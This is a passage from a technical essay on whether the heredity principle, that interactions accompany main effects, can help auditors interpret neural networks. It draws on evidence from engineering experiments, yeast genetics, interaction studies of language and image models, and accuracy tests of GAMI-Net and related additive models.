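where q runs from 0 to 2n, p runs from 1 to n, and every Φ and φ is a continuous function of one variable. Treat each inner sum as a learned feature. A function of ten inputs then needs only 21 features, each of them additive in the inputs, and the output is additive in the features. Neither step contains an interaction, so heredity holds throughout, yet f can be any continuous function at all.

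An auditor would gain little from this. The inner functions can be the same for every f, so they carry no information about the particular model. The theorem also guarantees only that the functions are continuous, so they can be too jagged to plot or learn. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks are a practical design based on the same idea, but they learn smoother one-variable functions. Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, notes that a one-layer version whose outer functions leave their input unchanged is exactly an additive model. That version is readable because its outer functions do nothing, but for the same reason it cannot represent interactions.

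### Shared hidden units and depth

For named inputs, a network's wiring limits which interactions are possible. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions From Neural Network Weights*, prove that inputs can interact only if they all feed, directly or through earlier layers, into at least one common hidden unit. A shared unit can create an interaction because it applies a nonlinear function to a sum. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, a ReLU unit that receives x₁ + x₂ − 1 outputs 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise, so it computes AND. If inputs never share a hidden unit, the network only adds their effects at the output.

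In an ordinary trained network, this result excludes almost no interactions, because the weights are generally nonzero and every input reaches every unit. A single unit with ten inputs could produce an interaction among the inputs in any of the 1,013 subsets of two or more. Tsang and colleagues therefore rank interactions by strength. At each first-layer unit, they take the smallest weight among the inputs involved and multiply it by a bound on the unit's influence on the output.

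Inferring interactions from weights can also miss real ones. In one test, part of the function to be learned was √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²), a three-way interaction. When Tsang and colleagues gave the network a separate subnetwork for each input, it approximated this part with separate parabolas, and the interaction nearly disappeared from the ranking. The score for detecting pairwise interactions in the whole function was 0.70, compared with 0.98 for a network without the extra subnetworks, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

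Depth multiplies whatever a single layer allows. If each layer may multiply features in pairs, the first layer can compute x₁x₂, the second x₁x₂x₃x₄, and the third a product of eight inputs. Ten layers reach order 1,024. Heredity at every layer does not prevent this. Suppose a layer may combine two features a and b only as

a + b + ab = (1 + a)(1 + b) − 1

which satisfies strong heredity. With eight inputs, three layers of such steps give

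(1 + x₁)(1 + x₂) … (1 + x₈) − 1

The network uses seven pairwise interactions: four in the first layer, two in the second and one in the third. Its output, expanded in terms of the inputs, has 8 main effects and 247 interactions, including one among all eight inputs.

Whether this helps an auditor depends on whether the intermediate features can be interpreted. If each has a clear meaning, seven small steps are much easier to check than 247 interactions. If none of them do, the list of seven is useless and the auditor has to go back to the inputs.

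### Heredity is not modularity

Strong heredity allows any two features with main effects to interact, so six such features can form 15 interacting pairs. If the features instead form two blocks of three, with interactions only inside a block, at most six pairs can interact, and an auditor can study each block separately.

Weak heredity can shorten the list of allowed pairs without producing modules. If only one of the six features has a main effect, weak heredity allows five pairs, one fewer than the two blocks do. But all five pairs include that feature, so together they can connect all six features into a single group.

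Nor does modularity imply heredity. The parity of three features with values −1 and +1 is their product, which depends on whether the number of −1s is odd or even. When the values are independent and equally common, parity has no main effects and no pairwise interactions, but it can sit entirely inside one block. All four combinations are possible:

| Function of six such features | Satisfies heredity? | Splits into two blocks of three? |
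|---|---|---|
| All six main effects, plus x₁x₂ and x₄x₅ | yes | yes |
| All six main effects, plus all 15 pairs | yes | no |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₄x₅x₆ | no | yes |
| All 15 pairs and no main effects | no | no |

Heredity and block structure can still complement each other. In the earlier example of 10,000 features with 100 active, the 4,950 pairs that strong heredity allows may all belong to one connected group. Without heredity, ten equal blocks that only allow interactions within a block leave 4,995,000 pairs. If the active features are spread evenly over the blocks, the two constraints together allow 450 pairs, in ten separate lists of 45.

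### What has to be added

Heredity restricts what a network computes only if the features stay fixed while the constraint applies. Otherwise training can replace x₁ and x₂ with their sum and difference. One could train the feature-producing layers first, freeze them, and then fit only the constrained part on top. However, freezing does not undo leakage, because a frozen feature labelled "fever" may already contain the combination of fever and rash.

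The tools of an AI agent, such as a document search or a calculator, come closer to meeting this condition because they have fixed identities. *Sparsity Is Necessary* (Majumdar, 2026) considers agents that choose from M tools, of which k₁ matter individually and k₂ pairs have joint effects, such as retrieving a document and then analyzing it. Under strong heredity and several technical assumptions, a number of observations proportional to (k₁ + k₂) log M is enough to identify the right tools and pairs. Most of the reduction in observations comes from assuming that few tools and pairs matter. Heredity contributes less, because without it there would be about M²/2 candidate pairs, and the logarithm of that number is only about twice log M.

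Modules need a separate constraint, which masks that hold selected weights at zero can provide. Di Cecco describes a network that assigns each first-layer unit to one input, lets second-layer units receive signals only from their own group, and then adds the groups' outputs. Reapplying the masks after every training step makes interactions between inputs impossible. Assigning units to blocks of features instead of single inputs would allow interactions only within a block, at least in the score before any conversion to a probability.

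A penalty is a softer alternative to a mask. Di Cecco measures interactions by exchanging the value of one variable between two data points and comparing the outputs before and after. In the clinic example, a patient with both symptoms and a patient with neither have risks that add up to 70 + 10 = 80. After they exchange fever values, each has one symptom, and the risks add up to 20 + 20 = 40. An additive model would give equal totals, so the difference of 40 shows an interaction. The loss penalizes the square of such differences. Di Cecco leaves for future work a variant that penalizes only exchanges between blocks, which would leave interactions inside each block unpenalized. Training applies the penalty only around the data it has seen, so forbidden interactions may remain elsewhere, whereas a mask prevents them for every input.

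The network also needs a limit on depth, or on how many times it may combine features that are already combinations. With fixed features, masks and a single layer of pairwise terms, the auditor's list would be complete. Such a model is close to existing additive models for named inputs, and it lacks much of what makes deep networks useful.

### Heredity as a guide to search

The theoretical case is better for using heredity to decide where to look first. It is natural to expect a large statistical gain from having fewer candidates, but Ye and Yang show that the gain is often small. They study the worst-case error of the best possible estimator for a model with p variables, r₁ main effects and r₂ interactions. Apart from constants, the noise and the sample size, this error grows with the larger of two quantities:

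r₁(1 + log(p/r₁)) and r₂(1 + log(K/r₂))

Here K is the number of pairs that the heredity rule allows, so heredity affects the error only through a logarithm. Take p = 10,000, r₁ = 100 and r₂ = 50. The main effects contribute about 561. The interactions contribute about 280 under strong heredity, 545 under weak heredity and 741 with no heredity rule. Strong heredity makes the list of pairs about 10,000 times shorter, but the larger of the two contributions falls only from 741 to 561, and weak heredity gives the same reduction. Strong heredity helps more when interactions are plentiful. If all 4,950 pairs among the active features interact, it reduces the larger contribution about tenfold.

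Savings in computation can be much greater. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two functions of four variables hidden among d independent inputs:

z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ and z₁z₂z₃z₄

The first is a staircase, in which each term multiplies the one before it by a new variable. Its pairwise term, z₁z₂, satisfies only weak heredity, because z₁ has a main effect and z₂ does not. A network can detect z₁ immediately, which makes z₁z₂ easier to find, and each later term becomes easier to find in the same way. For the lone product, the network has to find all four variables at once, and the initial training signal from them is of order d^(−3/2), or about one thousandth when d is 100. The staircase takes on the order of d training steps and the lone product on the order of d³. With 100 inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 100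 steps for the staircase and a million for the product. The general rule behind these figures is a conjecture, though Abbe and colleagues prove a version of it for two-layer networks, normally distributed inputs and a modified training procedure.

The earlier experiments in *The staircase property* show the same contrast. A five-layer network with 30 inputs learned a ten-step staircase almost perfectly, while the same network with the same settings learned nothing useful about the ten-way product alone.

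These results are about which functions are easy to learn, and a function can be easy to learn without satisfying heredity. For example, z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₂z₃ violates even weak heredity because neither z₂ nor z₃ has a main effect, but each term introduces only one new variable. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) proves that this looser condition is necessary, and with rare exceptions sufficient, for two-layer networks in a certain regime to learn a function from a number of samples proportional to d. A search could use the same condition and test z₂z₃ once it has found z₁z₂.

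Searching a finished network also avoids the problem of moving features, because training is over and the features can no longer change in response to the rule. *ProxySPEX* (2025) searches language models this way. It hides parts of the input, fits decision trees to the resulting outputs, and extracts the important interactions from the trees. The method relies on the fact that higher-order interactions usually come with lower-order ones among the same parts. It needed about a tenth as many runs of the model as an earlier method that did not use this pattern. The same procedure also found interactions between attention heads, which are components of the network itself.

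A search of this kind can miss the lender's pair because its two features have almost no main effects. An auditor could also test random pairs from outside the list. Finding no interaction in 300 such pairs would show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of the unlisted pairs interact. With 10,000 features, that could still leave as many as about 500,000 interacting pairs.

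## How often heredity holds in measured data and in trained models

A search guided by heredity finds most of the important interactions only if most of them have parents with main effects. Cox thought they usually do, and researchers can check by counting how many do. The largest counts come from engineering and yeast genetics, where the variables are named inputs. Counts for neural networks are newer and smaller, and most of them also concern inputs, not learned features.

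### Engineering experiments

In 2006 Li, Sudarsanam and Frey published a meta-analysis of 46 full factorial experiments, which Li's thesis, *System regularities in design of experiments and their applications*, also documents. A full factorial experiment tries every combination of the chosen settings, so it can estimate every main effect and interaction. Some experiments measured more than one outcome, which gave 113 data sets.

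To decide which effects were active, they used Lenth's method. It assumes that most of the effects in an experiment are really zero, so the typical size of the estimates shows how much noise there is. An effect that is much larger than this counts as active. For interactions between two factors, the results were:

| Parents with active main effects | Interactions that were active |
|---|---|
| Both | 33% |
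| One | 4.5% |
| Neither | 0.48% |

An interaction was almost 70 times as likely to be active with two active parents as with none. The estimates favor the relaxed version of Chipman's prior, since the probability of being active was above zero even for interactions with one active parent or none.

The share of active interactions that satisfy heredity also depends on how many main effects are active, so it cannot be read from the table alone. If 40% of main effects are active, independently of one another, then out of 1,000 pairs, 160 have two active parents, 480 have one and 360 have none. At the rates in the table, about 76 interactions are active. Of these, 53 (69%) satisfy strong heredity, and 98% satisfy weak heredity.

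The same rates give a very different answer when there are many features and few are active. In the earlier example of 10,000 features with 100 active, they imply about 1,600 active interactions among pairs with two active parents, 45,000 among pairs with one, and 235,000 among pairs with none. The auditor's list would contain 0.6% of the active interactions under strong heredity and 16% under weak heredity. In a real network, the rate for pairs with no active parents could well be much lower. But even if pairs with one active parent never interacted, the strong-heredity list would contain most of the active interactions only if fewer than about one in 30,000 pairs with no active parents interacted, compared with about one in 200 in this example.

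Engineering experiments may also overstate how often heredity holds. Experimenters usually test factors that they already expect to matter, and they can easily discard a factor that matters only in combination with another before collecting any data.

They also tend to vary each factor over a small range, which shrinks interactions more than main effects. If the outcome contains a product of two factors, halving both ranges halves the main effects but cuts the interaction to a quarter. A learned feature that goes from absent to fully present covers its whole range, so its interactions may be larger relative to its main effect.

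Whether an analysis finds an interaction also depends on the scale of the outcome, as Li, Sudarsanam and Frey show with an experiment on a clutch. In an invented example, two factors each double the drag in a clutch, and the four measurements are 1, 2, 2 and 4. Adding the separate effects predicts 3 for the last measurement, so the raw figures show an interaction, while their logarithms show none. Someone who studies a classifier must likewise choose between analyzing its probabilities and analyzing the scores used to compute them.

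No such change of scale can remove the interaction in the clinic where risk depends only on whether the two symptoms match. The risks there are 40, 20, 20 and 40, and any transformation that keeps their order leaves both main effects at zero.

Li's thesis also reports that most active interactions between two factors are synergistic. When the main effects raise the outcome, the interaction raises it further, and when they lower it, the interaction generally counteracts them. In the first version of the clinic, for example, the interaction adds 10 points to the risk for patients with both symptoms and for patients with neither. An auditor who ignored the interactions in such a system would underestimate its highest outputs.

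### Genes that matter only in combination

Geneticists call interactions between genes epistasis. *GAMETES* defines epistasis as pure if none of the genes involved has a main effect, and *Epistasis* notes that many regard pure epistasis as the "most diabolical form" of statistical interaction. Pure epistasis violates both forms of heredity.

*An omnibus permutation test on ensembles of two-locus analyses* gives a model of a disease that works this way. Each person carries two copies of each gene, and each copy comes in two versions, A or a for one gene and B or b for the other. If the disease affects 5% of the population, the risks are:

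| | BB | Bb | bb |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AA** | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| **Aa** | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| **aa** | 20% | 0% | 0% |

When both versions of each gene are equally common, a quarter of people have BB, half have Bb and a quarter have bb. The average risk is then 5% in every row and every column, so a study of either gene alone finds no effect. As in the clinic, this balance is easily upset. If 60% of the copies of the second gene are B, the first gene has a main effect.

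Real interactions between variables with no main effects exist, but they seem to be rare. Bloom, Kotenko and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic interactions contribute less than additive effects to quantitative trait variation*, studied 4,390 offspring of a cross between a laboratory strain of yeast and a vineyard strain. They measured 20 growth traits and tested pairs of positions across the whole genome, whether or not the positions had main effects. They found 205 interactions. Both positions had significant main effects in 153 of them, only one did in 36, and neither did in 16. Strong heredity would have excluded 25% of these interactions and weak heredity 8%. The 8% may be too high, because the false discovery rate was 10%, so about 20 of the 205 interactions are probably chance findings.

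Strong heredity holds less well when measured by variance instead of by the number of interactions. All pairs together accounted for a median of 9.2% of the variation in a trait, but pairs with two active parents accounted for only 4.5%. Pairs with at least one active parent accounted for nearly all of the 9.2%. The two measures differ because most interactions were too small to detect individually, and the 205 that were detected accounted for only about 40% of the interaction variance.

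Albert, Bloom and colleagues looked specifically for pure epistasis in *Genetics of trans-regulatory variation in gene expression* (2018). They measured the activity of 5,720 genes in 1,012 yeast offspring and found 387 interactions between pairs of positions in the genome. In three of these, neither position had a detectable main effect. As in the clinic example, gene activity depended on whether the two positions matched. It was at one level in offspring that inherited both from the same parent strain and at another in those that inherited one from each. Each of these three interactions explained only 2.6% to 3.6% of the variation.

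Three out of 387 is a cautious count, because Albert and colleagues excluded any position near a hotspot, a region that affects the activity of many genes. A much looser count is 111, the number of pairs that a search restricted to positions with main effects did not find, but many of these probably reflect errors in one of the two searches. Albert and colleagues conclude that pure epistasis can contribute only a little to the variation in gene activity.

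A larger cross fits Cox's expectation that large interactions accompany large main effects. In *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits*, Cromie, Lo and colleagues (2026) bred 9,344 strains from eight founders and grew them in ten conditions. They looked for the strongest interaction between each pair of chromosomes and found a significant one in 57% of cases, but the median interaction explained only 1.5% of the variance. Interactions above 5% appeared in only two conditions, cadmium and galactose. Each of these conditions also had one position with a large main effect, which explained 70% of the variance for cadmium and 42% for galactose.

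One reason heredity constraints usually hold comes from biology. According to *Epistasis*, genes that affect a trait that is either present or absent typically interact by masking, in which one version of a gene hides the effect of another gene. For example, if a chemical pathway needs two working genes, a fault in the first hides any fault in the second. The outcome is an AND of the two, and each gene has a main effect when working and faulty versions are both common.

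The evidence from genetics also has weaknesses. *Epistasis and cryptic QTL identified using modified bulk segregant analysis* notes that methods which fit main effects first can understate interactions. It also cites a screen of 23 million yeast double mutants that found about 900,000 interactions, or 4% of the pairs. Strong heredity fails more often than weak heredity in other species too. *Interaction models matter* reports rat data in which positions with main effects interact with positions that have none.

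### Words and image patches in trained models

A trained network doesn't necessarily inherit the regularities of its data, so researchers have to examine the network itself. *ProxySPEX* examines two models, one that classifies movie reviews as positive or negative and one that matches images to captions. For each of 20 reviews and 20 captioned images, it hides parts of the input to estimate an effect for each word, image patch or combination. It then lists the k largest effects and checks whether the smaller combinations inside each interaction are also on the list.

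There are three such checks. Suppose the list contains the constant, the main effects of words 1 and 2, and the interaction of words 1 and 3. The interaction has one parent on the list (the main effect of word 1) and one missing (the main effect of word 3).

| Measure | What it checks for each effect | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Staircase rate | Can one build the combination by adding one word at a time, with every step on the list? | 100% |
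| Direct subset rate | What share of the combinations with one word fewer are on the list? | 87.5% |
| Strong hierarchy rate | Are all the smaller combinations on the list? | 75% |

For pairs, the staircase rate corresponds to weak heredity and the strong hierarchy rate to strong heredity. In both models, the staircase rate was close to 100% and the direct subset rate stayed above 80%. The strong hierarchy rate declined as the list grew longer.

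The 80% rate is less impressive than it sounds, because it includes the constant and the main effects, which nearly always pass. If these made up 80 of the top 100 effects and all passed, the rate would be 80% even if none of the 20 interactions had a parent on the list. The staircase rate is better evidence because it can approach 100% only if nearly all the interactions pass or there are very few of them.

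The coding of the words also makes heredity more likely to hold. *ProxySPEX* hides each word half the time and codes hidden and visible as −1 and +1, or the reverse. In this coding, AND satisfies strong heredity, and so does a model that responds only when three particular words are all visible. A model that relies on pure conjunctions can therefore still show a high rate of heredity.

The performance of *ProxySPEX* is indirect evidence for heredity. The decision trees it fits to a model's outputs are good at finding interactions whose subsets are also important. They did poorly in a simulation that contained only ten random five-way interactions. On four real data sets, they predicted the models' outputs better than main effects alone did, which would be surprising if the important interactions usually lacked important subsets.

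In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) use the 0/1 coding and explain a network's output on one input as a sum of AND terms, which apply when all of certain variables are visible, and OR terms, which apply when at least one is. For language models and image classifiers, they chose ten words, phrases or image patches per input as the variables, which allows 2,048 terms. They also tested a network that classifies three-dimensional shapes, with nine variables. Depending on the model, an average of 10 to 79 terms per input had a sizable effect. The 100 largest terms reproduced the outputs for every way of hiding variables almost exactly, with an R² of 0.997.

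This is sparsity, meaning that few interactions matter, and it doesn't imply heredity. A network with 50 three-way interactions and no other effects would be just as sparse as one with 50 main effects and pairs, yet it would violate both forms of the rule. Sparsity may help an auditor more directly than heredity does, because it shortens the list without any assumption about parents. But the sizable terms are hard to find. A researcher can test all 1,024 combinations of hidden and visible variables when there are ten variables, but testing every combination is impossible with 300 words.

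A list of interactions made for one input also has to be useful for others. Zhang and colleagues found that, in photographs of people with eyeglasses, the 100 most frequent sizable interactions among parts of the face covered 83% of the sizable interactions in a typical photograph. For three-dimensional models of motorbikes, the figure was 69%.

Smaller combinations were also more likely to reflect something real about the task. Zhang and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on the test data and checked which interactions the two networks shared. More than 70% of the effect of single variables carried over, compared with 33% for six-way interactions. This supports a preference for simple terms, but limiting the number of variables in an interaction could achieve that without requiring parents.

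### Interactions between internal components

The proposal to constrain learned features depends on what happens inside the network, and there is much less evidence about that. *ProxySPEX* also treats 96 attention heads at a time as variables. It switches off different combinations of them and records how well Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers questions on American history. Interactions, especially those between heads in the same layer, accounted for much more of the variation in late layers than in early ones. But the three heredity rates cover only words and image patches, so they do not show whether heads that interact also matter individually.

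*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) comes closer to the proposal. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder but usually learns one dictionary of features for several layers together. The paper measures how strongly 1,536 such features interact at one layer and sorts them into 73 clusters on that basis. To test whether the clusters were meaningful, GPT-4o read descriptions of up to five features from a cluster and chose which of five other features belonged with them. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

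Learned features seem to interact in groups with related meanings, which is a promising sign for finding modules. Testing heredity would also require measuring each feature's main effect on the model's output.

### Parent concepts are not parents of an interaction

Research on sparse autoencoders uses "parent" and "hierarchy" in a different sense, in which a parent is a more general concept and a child is a more specific one within it. For example, *tennis* is a parent of *tennis racket*. The parent should be present whenever the child is, whereas the parents of an interaction, such as "star" and "coffee", can each occur without the other.

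The two ideas are independent. Let p be 1 when the parent concept is present and 0 otherwise, and let c be the same for the child. If the child never occurs without the parent, then

p × c = c

so the product of the two is simply the child. A parent and child concept therefore have no interaction that one could separate from the child's own effect. A perfect hierarchy of concepts would not show whether *tennis racket* interacts with some unrelated feature, or whether either of them matters alone.

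Concept hierarchies still affect an auditor's list, because autoencoders often represent them incorrectly. In feature absorption, the activation of a specific feature suppresses that of its more general parent. The *tennis* feature then does not activate on pictures of tennis rackets, so its real meaning becomes "tennis, except when there is a racket". If the model's output depends on *tennis* in combination with *child*, and five specific features have absorbed parts of *tennis*, an auditor would find six interactions instead of one, and each would look weaker than the real one.

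Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) compared six kinds of autoencoder on the internal representations of three image models in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* For most of the autoencoders, they built the hierarchy after training by checking which features tended to be active whenever certain others were. Even in an ordinary autoencoder, trained without any hierarchy, about a third of the features formed sensible parent-child relationships. But nearly all the hierarchies were shallow, with little beyond two levels. Some groupings followed language more than vision. For example, one parent feature for *pool* covered both swimming pools and billiard tables.

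Absorption was widespread. Besides the hard form, in which the parent feature does not activate, Grandien and colleagues found a soft form, in which the parent stays active but weakens as the child gets stronger. Whatever the activation threshold, whether the general concept counted as active would then depend on which specific concept was present.

One of the six autoencoders was designed with a hierarchy of 16 children for every parent. Its parents and children were active together as intended, but the children were almost never more specific than their parents, and Grandien and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy lacked semantic meaning. Sensible hierarchies had appeared in the ordinary autoencoder without any such constraint. The constraint applied to concepts, not interactions, but the result shows that a model can satisfy an imposed rule without achieving the rule's purpose.

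### Observing a rule and enforcing it

Even if most interactions obey heredity, enforcing it could badly hurt a model's performance on some tasks, because the exceptions may be concentrated there. Suppose that 98% of a language model's interactions obey weak heredity and that the other 2% all serve one task. Enforcing weak heredity would then do little harm on average but ruin performance on that task. The calculation with months may be such a task, because it needs a three-way interaction but no main effects.

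Trained networks may also obey heredity partly because training finds staircases more easily than lone products. A network may therefore lack pure interactions that the task requires, because training failed to find them. In that case, a heredity constraint would not make the network perform worse than it does now, but it would block an improvement that a better training method could have made.

Conversely, a network that often violates heredity might lose no accuracy under the constraint if it could learn different features that serve the same purpose. The counts above all come from systems that were not required to obey heredity, so they can't show how a network would adapt to the constraint. Measuring the constraint's effect on accuracy requires training the same kind of model on the same data with and without it.

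## Experiments on accuracy in models with named inputs

The cleanest tests of a heredity constraint use simulated data, because the researcher decides whether the true interactions obey the constraint. Bien and colleagues tested their hierarchical lasso this way. It limits the total size of a variable's interactions by the size of its main effect. Later researchers trained small neural networks and boosted trees on real tabular data. All of these experiments used named inputs rather than learned features.

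### Regressions with a known truth

Each simulated data set had 100 samples and 30 variables, which form 435 pairs. Bien and colleagues compared the hierarchical lasso with an all-pairs lasso and a lasso restricted to main effects. They also ran three versions of forward stepwise regression, which starts with an empty model and adds whichever term reduces the error most. The hereditary version may add an interaction only once both parents are in the model. For every method, they used the true function to pick the best setting, so the results show the best each could achieve.

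| True model | Result, averaged over 100 simulations |
|---|---|
| Main effects, and interactions only among variables that have them | The hierarchical lasso and the hereditary stepwise search predict best |
| Main effects, and interactions only among the other variables | The hierarchical lasso beats the all-pairs lasso |
| Interactions only | The all-pairs lasso beats the hierarchical lasso |
| Main effects only | Both main-effects methods and the hereditary stepwise search predict best |

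In the second row, the constraint helped even though every true interaction violates both forms of heredity, because main effects made up three quarters of the signal and the all-pairs lasso had trouble finding them among 435 products. By a rough calculation, with 100 samples, the strongest chance correlation between the outcome and any of 435 irrelevant products is likely to be around 0.3. Ten equal main effects that together explain half of the variance each have a correlation of only about 0.22. A penalty high enough to keep out nearly all the false products would therefore remove these main effects too, and a lower one would let many false products in.

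The hierarchical lasso partly avoids this dilemma because it shrinks interactions more and main effects less wherever the budget binds. It found fewer of the true interactions than the all-pairs lasso, but more of the main effects, which mattered more. Bien and colleagues also show that main effects that enter only to satisfy the constraint add nothing to the model's degrees of freedom, a measure of how closely a method can fit noise. The benefit in the second row therefore comes from favoring main effects, and a method that did so without any heredity rule might have predicted just as well.

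When there are interactions but no main effects, any association between a single variable and the outcome is noise. The hierarchical lasso still uses these associations to set its budgets. It identified fewer of the true interactions than the all-pairs lasso and predicted less accurately.

In both cases that violate heredity, the hereditary stepwise search predicted much worse than the hierarchical lasso and about as badly as a model with no interactions. To include a true interaction between x₁₁ and x₁₂, it must first add x₁₁ and x₁₂ separately, and neither reduces the error except by luck. The hierarchical lasso avoids this problem because it fits all the terms jointly. The difference matters for neural networks because the best-known network with a heredity constraint chooses its main effects first, as the stepwise search does.

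On real data the constraint made less difference. Bien and colleagues predicted resistance to six HIV drugs from mutations at more than 200 positions in the virus. When they compared models that used the same number of mutations, the weak-heredity version usually had a lower error than the all-pairs lasso for five of the drugs. When they put no limit on the number of mutations, no method was best for every drug, and for several drugs a model with only main effects seemed best.

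### How GAMI-Net works

Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2020), in *GAMI-Net*, built weak heredity into a neural network that adds up the outputs of many small subnetworks:

prediction = μ + Σ hⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Each h is a subnetwork with one input and each f is a subnetwork with two, by default with five hidden layers of 40 units. (In classification, the sum is a score that the model then converts into a probability.) Someone inspecting the model can plot every h as a curve and every f as a heat map. Training has three stages:

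1. **Main effects.** Only the one-input subnetworks train. The algorithm then ranks them by the variance of their outputs and adds them back one at a time, starting with the largest, while it tracks the error on separate validation data. It keeps the smallest set whose error is within 1% of the lowest.
2. **Interactions.** Weak heredity limits the candidates to pairs with at least one surviving main effect. Shallow trees give a quick estimate of how much of the remaining error each pair could explain, and the top 20 pairs get subnetworks. These train while the main effects stay fixed, and the algorithm prunes them in the same way.
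3. **Fine-tuning.** All the surviving subnetworks train together.

Without a further condition, the split between main effects and interactions would be arbitrary. In the first version of the clinic, the fever subnetwork could output 15F and the joint subnetwork 10FR. But they could also output 10F and 5F + 10FR, and every patient would get the same predicted risk. In the extreme case, fever's whole main effect could move into the joint subnetwork, and fever would seem to have no effect of its own. A heredity rule would then be meaningless. GAMI-Net therefore adds a penalty for every main effect and every interaction it belongs to:

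λ × | average over the data of hⱼ(xⱼ) fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) |

In the first split, the average of 15F × 10FR is zero, because R is +1 as often as −1. In the second, the average of 10F × (5F + 10FR) is 50, so training moves the misplaced 5F back to the main effect. Yang and colleagues call the zero-average condition marginal clarity. It discourages only the overlap between interactions and main effects, whereas Di Cecco's penalty discourages interactions themselves.

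The explainable boosting machine is an older model of the same additive form, and its search for pairs follows no heredity rule. Hu and colleagues describe it as consisting of small decision trees instead of subnetworks. The algorithm cycles through the variables many times, adding trees that each split on a single variable and correct some of the remaining error. It then does the same for selected pairs of variables. To select them, it divides the plane of each pair into four quadrants, predicts a constant in each, and ranks the pairs by how much this reduces the error. Any pair may enter, so the model satisfies strong heredity only because it keeps the main effects of all variables.

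### GAMI-Net with and without heredity

Yang and colleagues trained GAMI-Net with and without the heredity constraint on three data sets. The first was synthetic, with 10,000 samples and 100 variables, of which only six mattered. The second covered 45,211 bank clients, and the task was to predict who would open a term deposit. The third recorded hourly bicycle rentals over two years. The table gives the root mean squared error (lower is better) for the synthetic and bicycle data. For the bank data it gives the AUC (higher is better), the chance that the model ranks a random client who opened a deposit above a random one who did not.

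| Model | Synthetic, error | Bank, AUC (%) | Bicycles, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAMI-Net with weak heredity | 1.044 | 93.33 | 53.68 |
| GAMI-Net without heredity | 1.045 | 93.33 | 53.68 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1.799 | 93.16 | 57.48 |
| Additive splines, no interactions | 2.450 | 91.53 | 100.22 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees, any interactions) | 1.634 | 93.01 | 42.33 |
| Ordinary neural network | 2.615 | 92.29 | 43.35 |

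Removing the heredity constraint made practically no difference to accuracy. Yang and colleagues conclude that the constraint makes the search faster and the model more orderly without reducing accuracy.

But on the real data sets the constraint excluded very few pairs. The bicycle model kept 9 of its 12 main effects, so weak heredity ruled out only 3 of the 66 possible pairs, those among the other three variables. The bank model kept 11 of 16 main effects, so weak heredity ruled out 10 of 120 pairs. Strong heredity would have ruled out about half of the pairs in each case, but the experiment tested only weak heredity.

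On the synthetic data, weak heredity ruled out 88% of the pairs once the six relevant variables were known. Here the true interactions happen to obey the rule, although the formula suggests otherwise. It contains the term

3 sin(2πx₃x₄)

and no separate term for x₃ or x₄. Averaged over x₄, however, this term is 0 when x₃ is 0, about 1.9 when x₃ is 0.5, and 0 again when x₃ is 1. So x₃ has a main effect, and so does x₄. Yang and colleagues point out that the other interacting pair, x₅ and x₆, also has main effects once one applies the functional ANOVA. The function therefore satisfies strong heredity, and the test could not have shown what happens when a needed interaction violates the rule.

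GAMI-Net recovered exactly the right six main effects and two interactions in this test. The explainable boosting machine returned 100 main effects and 20 interactions, and the eight correct terms accounted for only about 80% of its total importance. An auditor would much prefer eight terms to 120. Most of this advantage presumably comes from pruning, which GAMI-Net also does without the heredity constraint.

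Hu and colleagues built a tree-based model that fits straight lines inside each branch and searches all pairs of inputs with no heredity rule. On simulated data and home mortgage data, it performed about as well as GAMI-Net, and both were generally better than the explainable boosting machine. Their model and GAMI-Net differ in many ways besides heredity, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of heredity, but the results show no sign of a large effect in either direction.

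### Methods that drop or relax the constraint

Hung, Lin and Calhoun (2025), in *Sparse Deep Additive Model with Interactions*, argue that heredity makes models miss interactions between variables that have no main effects. Their own method has no heredity constraint, but its first step examines each variable separately and keeps it only if the outcome, averaged over everything else, changes with that variable. They call this average change a footprint. Later steps consider only pairs of variables kept in the first step.

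For independent variables, a footprint is the same as a main effect in the functional ANOVA, so the method searches under strong heredity, although Hung and colleagues don't use that term. They acknowledge that XOR leaves no footprint and that their screening would miss it, but they consider such exact symmetry rare in practice.

Their simulations have 150 samples and 150 variables. One of the six test functions consists only of joint terms of the form

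exp(sin xᵢ + cos xⱼ − 1)

This function is the product of a function of xᵢ and a function of xⱼ, both always positive. Neither factor averages to zero, so both variables have main effects and the interaction satisfies strong heredity. The new method's error on it was 0.46, compared with 5.85 for GAMI-Net and 0.52 for NODE-GAM, an additive model with no interactions.

These figures do not show that heredity reduces accuracy, because GAMI-Net was also far behind, with an error of 5.83 against 0.68, on a function with only main effects, where a rule about interactions should hardly matter. With so few samples, it probably did poorly for other reasons. The figure of 5.85 also looks like a mistake. It nearly repeats the 5.83 and has the same standard deviation of 3.09, while every other method had a somewhat or much smaller error on the function with only joint terms.

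In *Univariate-Guided Interaction Modeling*, Echarghaoui and Tibshirani (2026) made heredity an option in one version of their method and left it off by default. For each pair of variables, they regress the outcome on both variables and their product. They then sort the pairs by the p-value of the product term and cut the list at an unusually large gap between consecutive p-values. They don't use the variables' main effects to choose pairs, so the method could select the interaction in the clinic where only matching symptoms matter.

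The experiments compared four versions of the method with glinternet, which enforces strong heredity. The simulations included true models that obey weak heredity, some that violate it, and some with only interactions or only main effects. The table gives averages over all the simulations.

| | Glinternet (strong heredity) | New method, four versions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained in new data | 35% | 30–33% |
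| Share of true interactions found | 49% | 19–20% |
| Share of selected interactions that were false | 71% | 19–60% |
| Number of terms in the model | 6,227 | 10–12 |

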